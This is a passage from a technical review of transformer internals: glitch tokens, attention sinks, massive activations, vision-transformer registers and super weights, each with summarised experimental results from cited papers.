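Glitch tokens can weaken a model's safeguards as well as cause wrong output. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitches in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. These are individual forum posts and a bug report, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in those models.

### Is every glitch token under-trained?

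The share of tokens classed as glitch tokens depends heavily on the test. Tang and colleagues ask a model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and call it a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens make up between 11.86% and 19.50% of the vocabulary, many times the share that Land and Bartolo found. The table compares the two approaches on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have vocabularies of the same size.

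| Criterion | Model | Tokens that fail | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% in all three prompts, top 2% only | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.43% |
| Fails to repeat | Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Fails to repeat or spell | Llama 3.1 8B | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Fails to repeat, spell or count | Llama 3.1 8B | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Some of this gap comes from the scoring. Tang and colleagues require an exact copy, and they include partial UTF-8 sequences, which the stricter search leaves out. Their two extra tasks also test skills that have little to do with a token's frequency. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has the same vocabulary but fails on only 15,878 tokens. Tang and colleagues argue that counting failures are specific to certain tokens, since the models correctly count the characters in at least 80% of their tokens, but those tokens might be shorter than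 the ones they miscount.

*GlitchPatch* doesn't compare its 22,026 glitch tokens with training counts, so it can't show how many are under-trained, and some may not be. Under the strict test, glitch tokens are closely linked to under-training, but Jamba's opening marker is an exception.

Under-training explains why a model fails on a token better than it explains what the model produces instead. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* suggests a rough pattern. With a few tokens, such as "referentziak", the model fills in any word that suits the context, leaves a blank or copies the previous word. The survey's guess is that these tokens hardly occurred in training. Other tokens seem to have kept part of a meaning. The model replaces "everydaycalculation" with names like "percentcalc" and "FractionCal". It associates "kasarangang", the Cebuano word for "moderate", with temperature, which the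 survey attributes to descriptions of climate in the Cebuano Wikipedia.

DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so the author couldn't check either guess against token counts. The pattern also doesn't explain some of the strangest outputs. For several unrelated tokens, the model outputs the same pair of symbols, "►▼". If the tokens' vectors are nearly identical, the model might process them as the same token, but the survey didn't examine the embeddings. A lack of training also doesn't explain why ChatGPT produced "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" rather than some other word.

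## 2023: attention sinks on the first tokens

In 2023, two groups found that language models rely on heavy attention to tokens with little meaning. Three researchers at Qualcomm were trying to make models work at 8-bit precision, while a group from MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA wanted a chatbot that could continue a conversation indefinitely without running out of memory. Both groups attributed the heavy attention to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one.

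The two results aren't fully independent. The second group published three months later and cited the first. Its lead author, Xiao, had also already co-written SmoothQuant, a paper on quantisation. But the groups used different models and methods, and neither set of experiments relies on the other.

### Heads that leave the residual stream unchanged

In 2021, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort suggested that extreme values in BERT's residual stream make some heads attend to separators. In *Quantizable Transformers*, they proposed a reason why training would produce such values.

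In BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, the feed-forward blocks in layers 10 and 11 output some values more than six standard deviations from the mean. Over 97% of these outliers were at separators, full stops and commas, and all of the outliers were in seven of the 768 coordinates. Coordinate 180 had the most. The attention head associated with it (loosely, because every head reads all 768 coordinates) gave almost all its attention to the same uninformative tokens. Their value vectors were small, so the head added almost nothing to the residual stream. In an image model, the outliers were mostly at background patches, and a head in the next layer attended to those patches.

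Clark and colleagues had already suggested that BERT's heads attend to separators as a no-op. Bondarenko and colleagues added that, for this to work, training has to push the separators' scores far above the rest, because softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero. In a text with two separators and 126 other tokens, if the separators' scores are 8.7 higher than the rest, the other tokens together still get 1% of the attention. Reducing that to 0.01% takes a gap of 13.4.

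LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before the next attention block, so the preceding feed-forward block has to output very large values to produce such a gap. The unwanted weights never reach zero, so the gradient keeps widening the gap, and the outliers should keep growing as long as training continues.

### Clipping and gating

If this account is right, a model with an easier way to silence a head should develop smaller outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tested two such changes by training models from scratch. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

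$$a'_{ij} = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,a_{ij} + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.025$, a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.8975 and any weight below about 0.024 becomes exactly zero. A clipped weight also has no gradient, so it stops pushing the scores apart.

The second change, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that a small trained network computes from the token's vector. When this number is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. The simplest version adds 780 weights to each layer of BERT-base.

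The table shows results for BERT-base and a 125-million-parameter OPT model. "Largest value" is the largest value at the output of an attention layer, averaged over test inputs.

| Model | Attention | Perplexity | Largest value | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
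| OPT | standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT | gated | 15.50 | 35.8 | 16.25 |
| OPT, extra weight decay | standard | 15.96 | 87.7 | 39.46 |
| OPT, extra weight decay | clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT, extra weight decay | gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |

Both changes nearly eliminated the damage from quantisation in BERT. A further test supports the idea that exact zeros matter. Clipping only at the top of the range ($\zeta = 1.03$, $\gamma = 0$) left the largest value at 741, while clipping only at the bottom ($\gamma = -0.03$) reduced it to 20.

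The results for OPT are less clear. Gating worked, but clipped softmax didn't, and Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this. Extra weight decay on the LayerNorm scales also shrank the largest values without any change to attention, but it made quantisation worse, so the size of the largest value doesn't fully predict the damage from quantisation.

In the image model, adding both gating and an extra LayerNorm at the input raised 8-bit accuracy from 69.24% to 79.82%. The extra LayerNorm alone reached 79.62%, and gating alone 79.16%. Either change alone therefore gave nearly all of the gain, although only gating gives attention heads a new way to do nothing.

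The largest model they trained had 1.3 billion parameters. Gating reduced its perplexity at 8 bits from 989.6 to 29.95, but this was still more than twice its full-precision perplexity of 12.21.

### Adding one to the denominator

A month later, Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed a smaller change. Miller, a programmer, argued in this blog post that softmax suits a choice between alternatives, whereas an attention head should also be able to add nothing. The proposed remedy was to add one to the denominator:

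$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}$$

If three tokens each have a score of −10, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of one third. Miller's version gives each about 0.00005, so the head's output nearly vanishes. The ratios between the tokens' weights don't change. The extra 1 has the same effect as an invisible token whose score is always 0 and whose value vector is zero.

Miller objected to clipped softmax because clipped weights get no gradient, which Bondarenko and colleagues considered useful for stopping outliers from growing. Miller claimed to be 99.44% sure that the extra 1 would solve the outlier problem, but had run no experiments and invited readers to try it.

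*From Attention to Activation* later did so, using the formula as its modified softmax. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46% to 4%. The share of combinations of head and attending token in which the first token received the most attention fell from 53% to 2%. The prediction about outliers mostly failed. The largest activation at the first token, averaged over layers, fell from 7,018 to 1,134, but the outliers at later tokens remained.

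### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

The second group started from a memory problem. To generate a token, a model needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it, and a program stores these in a cache to avoid recomputing them. For Llama 2 7B at 16 bits, the cache grows by about half a megabyte per token. Models also tend to fail on texts longer than those they were trained on, and for Llama 2 that limit is 4,096 tokens.

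An obvious remedy is to keep only the most recent tokens in the cache. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this fails as soon as the text outgrows the cache and the program drops the first token. They tested Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
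| The first 4 and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

According to *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an August 2025 account from MIT Han Lab, Xiao found the pattern by plotting attention in Llama 2 and similar models. In Llama 2 7B, the first two layers mostly attend to nearby tokens, but almost all later layers attend heavily to the first token. In texts of 4,096 tokens, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first. The first four words of a book can hardly matter that much to a prediction tens of thousands of words later. Xiao called such heavily attended tokens attention sinks, after the sinks of graph theory, which are nodes that arrows enter but never leave.

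Four line breaks worked almost as well as the original first tokens, which suggests that the model only needs some token in those positions. If later predictions needed the meaning of the opening words, line breaks couldn't have replaced them, because they contain none of that meaning. The small remaining difference could reflect a little lost meaning, or line breaks may be slightly worse sinks.

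This test used only line breaks as replacements, though, and they resemble the separators and full stops that attract attention in BERT. A baseline method used by Xiao and colleagues gives better evidence that the choice of token hardly matters. For every new token, this method reruns the model on the most recent part of the text. Perplexity stays low even though that part can begin with any word. In the simple cache, the oldest remaining token is also an arbitrary word, but the model computed its key and value with other tokens before it. This suggests that a token works as a sink if the model processed it first.

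Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of initial tokens they kept. The total cache size was 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 7B and 2,048 for the other models.

| Initial tokens kept | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.90 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 3,359.95 |
| 1 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 11.88 |
| 2 | 12.12 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 10.51 |
| 4 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 9.59 |
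| 8 | 12.12 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 9.54 |

All four model families did worse without their first token, but the decline was far smaller for Falcon and Pythia than for the other two. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models generally need about four initial tokens. In this table, only Llama 2 needs more than one. They suggested that models use several sinks because their training texts didn't all start with the same token, but this doesn't explain why one was enough for the other three.

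Their method, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens in the cache alongside the most recent ones. It numbers positions by place in the cache, so the distances between tokens never exceed those in the model's training texts. With StreamingLLM, models from all four families kept a stable perplexity over four million tokens and generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast as the baseline that reruns the model. When Xiao and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B Chat a long stream of school science questions, it answered 91.37% of the easier ones correctly, about as many as when given each question separately. With a cache of recent tokens only, it answered 0.12% correctly.

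StreamingLLM doesn't increase the amount of earlier text a model can use. In a test with a cache of 2,048 tokens, a version of Llama 2 retrieved 75.30% of answers that were 1,840 tokens back and none that were 2,300 tokens back.

### What deleting a sink does to the other weights

Xiao and colleagues explained the collapse by the softmax denominator. Suppose the sink has a score of 8 and each of 1,000 other tokens has a score of −2. The sink's weight is

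$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 1000\,e^{-2}} = \frac{2981}{2981 + 135} \approx 0.96$$

The other tokens share the remaining 4%, or about 0.000043 each. If a program deletes the sink, the denominator shrinks from 3,116 to 135, and each of the other weights rises to 0.001, about 23 times its previous value. Deleting a token with weight $a$ multiplies all other weights by $1/(1-a)$, so deleting a sink with half the attention only doubles them.

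If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output also becomes about 23 times as large. The head was adding almost nothing to the residual stream, and now it adds the full average of 1,000 value vectors. This happens in every head that relied on the sink, so later layers receive inputs unlike any from training.

Miller's formula can produce the original weights without a sink. If the 1,000 tokens have scores of −10 instead of −2, the extra 1 makes up 96% of the denominator and each token's weight is 0.000043. But a model has to learn such scores in training, so adding the 1 to an already trained model wouldn't repair it.

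The cache experiments fit this explanation but don't isolate it, because dropping a token removes both its key and its value. The collapse could come partly from losing the value vector, if the heads use it to add something to the residual stream.

### Training models with a sink

Xiao and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on the Pile to see whether a model would use a sink designed for the purpose. One was a standard model. Another, the zero sink, used Miller's softmax. Two more had one and two learnable tokens, respectively, at the start of every training text. The table gives the models' perplexity on one long text, with a total cache of 1,024 tokens. Learnable sinks count as the first of the initial tokens.

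| Model | No initial tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| One learnable sink | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Two learnable sinks | 1,262 | 25.73 | 18.05 | 18.05 |

The model with one learnable sink needed only that token as a sink, and it did about as well as the standard model on seven language tests. But it depended on its sink far more than the standard model depended on its first tokens. A learnable sink moves the dependence to a known token without reducing it, and adding a second sink only spreads it over two tokens.

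In these figures, the standard model did as well with two initial tokens as with four, and nearly as well with one, although MIT Han Lab later wrote that it needed four.

The zero sink is harder to interpret, partly because it is unclear whether the 29,214 comes from removing the extra 1 as well. The model still did better with further initial tokens, so Xiao and colleagues concluded that the extra 1 solves only part of the problem. This seems to conflict with *From Attention to Activation*, where the first token received 4% of attention, but the two experiments measured different things. A model might give its first token little attention on average and still depend on it in a few heads. The experiments also used different architectures and training data, and nobody has reported both measurements for the same model.

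OpenAI used a learned version of the idea in gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights released in August 2025. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains that gpt-oss replaces the 1 with $e^s$, where $s$ is a number the model learns separately for each head. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites Miller as well as Xiao and colleagues.

This didn't remove the sinks entirely. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found them on the first token of the smaller gpt-oss model, more strongly in some layers than in others. It hypothesizes that the model still needs the first token to add a constant vector to the residual stream, because $s$ can absorb attention but has no value vector. If so, heads use sinks to add this vector as well as to do nothing.

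### Why the first token?

Xiao and colleagues inferred that softmax makes a sink necessary and that the causal mask determines where it forms. All later tokens can attend to the first one, so it is the easiest token to train into a sink. They didn't test this by changing the mask.

*From Attention to Activation* describes a GPT-2 model trained without the causal mask for the first ten tokens, so that all ten could attend to one another. The fifth token dominated the attention map instead of the first. The mask therefore affects which token becomes the sink, but this model still formed a sink when ten tokens were equally visible.

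Position vectors were not necessary either. In short training runs, a GPT-2 model without them gave 10% of its attention to the first token, compared with 17% for a model with them. The first token is still recognisable without position vectors because the mask lets it attend only to itself.

These experiments explain where sinks form better than what they are for. Xiao and colleagues regarded the attention on the first token as surplus that has to go somewhere, but researchers later proposed that sinks also limit how much information tokens exchange.

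## 2024: massive activations and their link to attention sinks

Xiao and colleagues explained why a model collapses when it loses its sink, but not how a trained model makes one token attract so much attention in so many layers. In their 2024 paper on massive activations, Sun and colleagues found a likely answer in the residual stream, where the tokens that act as sinks have a few enormous values at the same coordinates in every text.

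### A few values at fixed coordinates

They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. The table gives typical values from a middle layer of three models. Mixtral 8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral.

| Model | Four largest magnitudes | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
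| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | the first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | the first token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | the first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

For the sentence "Herons eat fish.", Llama 2 7B should therefore have four massive activations among its 20,480 values, two at "Her" and two at the full stop. It has only two in a text with no full stop or line break. In Llama 2 70B, some massive activations exceed 15,000, and they also occur at numerals such as the "2" in a date. Chat training left the sizes and positions of massive activations largely unchanged, although the ones at line breaks disappeared in Mixtral.

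To see where the values arise, Sun and colleagues ran the models on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In Llama 2 7B, the values appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In Llama 2 13B, they appear in layer 4. A single layer produces them, so they don't build up gradually across layers. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) traces tokens with such values to the input direction that a module amplifies most.

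### Outlier dimensions, outlier features and massive activations

Researchers have used three definitions for large values in the residual stream, which identify different things. Kovaleva and colleagues identified outlier dimensions from BERT's weights, while Dettmers and colleagues identified outlier features from activations. Both definitions describe a whole coordinate, but a massive activation is a single number at one token and one coordinate.

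Sun and colleagues searched Llama 2 for outlier features, counting a coordinate if it met the thresholds from *LLM.int8()* on more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of them at the coordinates of the massive activations. An overlap was unlikely because an outlier feature has to be large at 6% of tokens, or about 246 in a text of 4,096, so a coordinate that is huge at only one or two tokens can't qualify. But the result does show that the massive-activation coordinates 1415 and 2533 aren't also large at a substantial share of other tokens.

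The boundary between massive activations and outlier dimensions is less clear. Other researchers had found an outlier weight in Llama 2 13B's normalisation layers and shown that the model collapses without it. Sun and colleagues point out that this weight is at coordinate 2100, one of the model's two coordinates with massive activations.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

To test whether the models use these values, Sun and colleagues changed them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They measured accuracy as an average over five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

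| Change | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, perplexity | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing four massive activations is enough to destroy the 7B model's performance. Zeroing four activations of about median size did no harm, but this is a weak control because it changes each value by only about 0.2, while zeroing a massive activation changes it by hundreds or thousands.

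Replacing the massive activations with their averages from other texts made almost no difference to the model's predictions. If the activations carried information about the text, the replacement would destroy that information and should make predictions worse. It had little effect even though the largest value in the 7B model varies between texts with a standard deviation of 141, far more than the size of an ordinary activation. The model therefore needs a large number at that place, but the number doesn't have to depend on the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases, which are numbers that a neural network adds whatever the input.

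They also suggest that the biases end up at these tokens because every later token can attend to the first token, and because a full stop or an "and" has little meaning for the model to lose. The values may appear only after a few layers because the model first has to pass on what the token means. They didn't test these ideas.

### From a large value to a sink

RMSNorm offers an explanation of how a large value could attract attention. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507. In a vector of 4,096 entries, they determine the divisor almost alone:

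$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4$$

After normalization, but before the learned scale is applied, these two coordinates are about 55.1 and −32.5, and an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. The attention block's input for this token is therefore nearly the same vector in every text, whatever the token was, and so are the key and value that each head computes from it. Setting the massive activations to zero should undo this by lowering the divisor. The other entries would then return to their normal size, and the input would again resemble that of an ordinary word.

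A constant key can serve as a sink if most queries match it better than they match other keys. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in the attention scores before softmax, averaged over heads. Scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while scores for the tokens with massive activations were slightly positive, so softmax gave those tokens most of the attention. In Llama 2 7B, the pattern starts in layer 3, directly after the massive activations appear. Both the first token and the first full stop attract attention, so sinks aren't limited to the start of a text.

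They then split each head's output into the part that comes from these tokens and the part that comes from all the others:

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \in C} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j + \sum_{j \notin C} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", it contains "Summer" and the first full stop. Within a layer, the first sum was almost identical for every later token, and it remained very similar with other prompts. In effect, attending to the sink adds a constant vector. This differs slightly from the no-op account, in which the head adds almost nothing, but the two are consistent if the constant is small.

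### Training with explicit biases

If models develop massive activations in order to get a constant key and value, a model that already has these shouldn't need them. Sun and colleagues gave each head a learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and a learned value $\mathbf{v}'$, which don't belong to any token:

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\,\mathbf{v}_j + e^{b_i}\,\mathbf{v}'}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} + e^{b_i}}, \qquad b_i = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}'}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

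They trained three small GPT-2 models on about two billion tokens: a standard one, one with a learnable sink token at the start of every text, and one with these explicit biases. All three reached a validation score of 3.04. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is probably the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Massive activations disappeared only in the model with explicit biases, where most of the attention went to $\mathbf{k}'$ from the early layers on.

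The sink token probably didn't help because it passes through the same blocks as any other token. The model still has to make the token's vector unusual to give it a distinctive key in every layer, whereas the explicit biases enter each head directly.

Three other designs also failed to remove the massive activations. One set $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ to zero, which gives Miller's softmax. Another added an extra learned coordinate to the queries and keys. The third added a constant $\mathbf{v}'$ to the head's output outside the softmax. Miller's softmax lets a head get rid of attention but doesn't provide a constant to add, while a constant outside the softmax doesn't absorb any attention. This suggests that GPT-2 uses massive activations both to absorb attention and to add a constant. But in *Quantizable Transformers*, gating nearly eliminated the outliers in BERT and a small OPT model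 without supplying a constant, so whether one is needed may depend on the model.

### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token, usually adding a classification token whose final vector represents the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why LOST, a method that finds objects using a model's internal features, worked well with the image model DINO but poorly with its stronger successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the background that were absent from DINO's.

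The spots appeared at tokens whose vectors were about ten times as long as normal. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had a norm, or vector length, above 150. These tokens became distinct around layer 15 of 40, emerged after about a third of training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes. Most were at patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the vectors contained. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy at identifying the patch's position and what the whole image shows.

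| Token | Position of the patch | Aircraft models | Car models | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patch | 41.7% | 17.1% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| High-norm patch | 22.8% | 79.1% | 85.2% | 69.0% |
| Classification token | not tested | 87.3% | 91.5% | 86.0% |

High-norm tokens contained less information about their own patch and much more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store and process global information. They proposed adding separate tokens, called registers, to the input for this purpose and discarding them at the end. When they trained three kinds of vision transformer with registers, the high norms vanished from the patches. In DINOv2, the high norms moved to the registers, and a single register was enough to clean up the attention maps. With registers, LOST's score on one set of photographs rose from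 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 for OpenCLIP.

Sun and colleagues interpret registers as biases instead. They found massive activations in large versions of DINOv2 and CLIP, but not in MAE. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations were all in one of the four registers, and the classification token gave that register most of its attention. They then replaced all register vectors, in every layer, with averages over 10,000 images, so that the registers couldn't carry any information about the current image. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in the three smaller ones.

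The two results are compatible, because a classifier can find information in a token even if the model never uses that information. When Darcet and colleagues trained a classifier on a register, it recognised aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, so registers do contain global information. The replacement test shows that the model can classify ImageNet pictures without this information, but the test doesn't cover tasks such as segmentation, which need details of each part of the image. The bias account therefore has better support for classification than for vision in general.

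*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and edits their activations to imitate registers in a model that is already trained. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares architectures and counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. This avoids choosing a cutoff by hand, but every model then has outliers by definition, so the count can't show which models have the problem.

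### Super weights

A massive activation can depend on very few weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. These super weights are in the last matrix of a feed-forward block. *The Super Weight*, Apple's overview of this research, calls the corresponding activations super activations.

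In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. Zeroing one weight in Mistral 7B made its perplexity infinite, and zeroing three in Llama 3 8B had the same effect. Zeroing two in the one-billion-parameter OLMo raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. They also ran OLMo on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes every time.

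In five other models, including versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, Subramanian and colleagues instead zeroed the two largest weights, with no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that super weights aren't universal. But Yu and colleagues had selected weights by the activation spikes they cause, and that method wasn't used on these five models. The experiment therefore shows only that the largest weights aren't necessarily the important ones. For example, Qwen2.5's largest weights are bigger than OLMo's, yet zeroing them had no measurable effect.

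*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration on a larger scale, where the whole model depends heavily on a handful of experts.

### Moving the outliers into a prefix

Massive activations are especially harmful to quantisation when all tokens share one scale. In *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, Son, Park and colleagues (2024) asked whether a better attention sink at the start of the text could prevent them in the rest of it.

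The CushionCache method builds a short prefix one token at a time. At each step, it tries the tokens in the vocabulary on a 512-token sample text and picks the one that leaves the smallest rounding error. It keeps the token only if the error falls by at least half. It then fine-tunes the prefix's keys and values, without changing the model, and stores them for reuse with every prompt.

In Llama 2 7B, the largest input to the last layer fell from 2,461 to 26, while the median barely changed. The table gives perplexities with weights and activations quantized to 8 bits, using one fixed scale for all tokens.

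| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits with the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 9,250 | 5.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.13 | 9,759 | 7.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.25 | 85.51 | 5.84 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.86 | 11.45 | 11.00 |

Llama 2 7B kept a perplexity of 5.47 even without the prefix when each token had its own scale. Massive activations occur at so few tokens that per-token scales can limit the damage to those tokens, but these scales can't do the same for outlier features.

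Most of the benefit came from the choice of tokens. In a test on Llama 3 8B that recomputed the shared scale for each input, the token search alone raised average accuracy from 58.94% to 67.78%, and fine-tuning added less than one percentage point.

When the prefix was added, attention moved to it from the sinks in the text. A model evidently doesn't need large activations in the text if earlier tokens already provide a sink. But attention and activations changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which causes the other. Son and colleagues started from the idea that sinks cause outliers, while Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations cause sinks.

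### Exceptions in other models

Sun and colleagues zeroed massive activations in only two language models, both versions of Llama 2, and trained explicit biases only into a small GPT-2. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments on more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of their models. Gated feed-forward blocks, the kind Llama uses, multiply two projections together.

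| Model | Gated feed-forward blocks | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | yes | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | yes | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo 7B | yes | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Falcon 7B | no | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | yes | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon 2 11B | no | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | yes | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| GPT-2 | no | 30.42 | 30.57 |
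| OPT 6.7B | no | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting massive activations to their mean values left perplexity unchanged in all ten models, so the claim that they are constant generalises well. The claim that models can't do without them does not generalise well, and OLMo 2 had no massive activations.

Owen and colleagues note that removing massive activations was mostly harmless in models without gated blocks. But Phi-4 and the larger Gemma 2 have gated blocks and removal did them little harm, so gating can't be the whole explanation. They also noticed a weak tendency for removal to do more harm when the values jump in the early layers, stay flat and drop at the end, as in Llama 2 7B. In Falcon 2 11B, by contrast, the values rise in several steps. This pattern may partly reflect the method, which zeroes the values only where they first appear. If later layers keep adding to them, the model may rebuild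 much of what was removed.

The results also depend on the beginning-of-sequence marker, which Sun and colleagues left out by default even though many models are always trained with it. Without the marker, Gemma 2 9B had no massive activations and its perplexity rose to 122.60. When the marker was included but the massive activations were set to zero, its perplexity was only 7.09, so the model needs the marker for more than producing massive activations. Owen and colleagues also found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in some models, which doesn't fit the idea that they occur only at tokens with little meaning.

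Their training experiments confirmed that explicit key and value biases shrink the largest activations in GPT-2. Throughout training, however, that model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and this weakness did not show up in its validation score. They then trained Llama-style models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tried two other remedies. Dynamic Tanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, and target variance rescaling keeps the spread of the weights near a chosen value during training.

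| Change | Largest value | Median | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Key and value biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Biases and variance rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh and variance rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

The explicit biases did not reduce the largest value in this model. If each pair of figures comes from the same hidden state, the model with biases no longer meets the definition of massive activations, because its largest value, 1,512, is less than 500 times the median. The model with variance rescaling still meets it, with a largest value of 235. Because the definition uses a ratio, a change in the ordinary values can change whether a model meets it.

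Attention remained concentrated on one or two tokens in all six models. In the model with biases alone, it went to the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the opening marker. Dynamic Tanh treats each coordinate separately, so one large value can't shrink the others, but the model that used it still concentrated its attention, though less strongly. The RMSNorm mechanism may explain how Llama 2 forms its sinks, but a model can form them without that mechanism and without massive activations.

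## 2024 to 2026: what attention sinks are for, and models built without them

The RMSNorm mechanism may explain how one token can attract attention in almost every layer, but not why training produces such a token. Xiao and colleagues thought heads put surplus attention on the first token. From 2024, other researchers proposed more specific purposes for sinks, and some trained models whose heads can add little or nothing to the output without needing a sink.

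Several of them used a measure from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For a text of $T$ tokens, it averages the attention that each head gives to the first token, then counts the heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink ratio} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}a^{(l,h)}_{i1} > \epsilon\right]$$

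$L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the number of heads in each layer. With a threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens, the sink ratio is 99.02% in Llama 3 8B and 77.00% in GPT-2 XL. Even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters has sinks. The ratio falls as the texts get longer or the threshold rises, so figures from different studies are rarely comparable.

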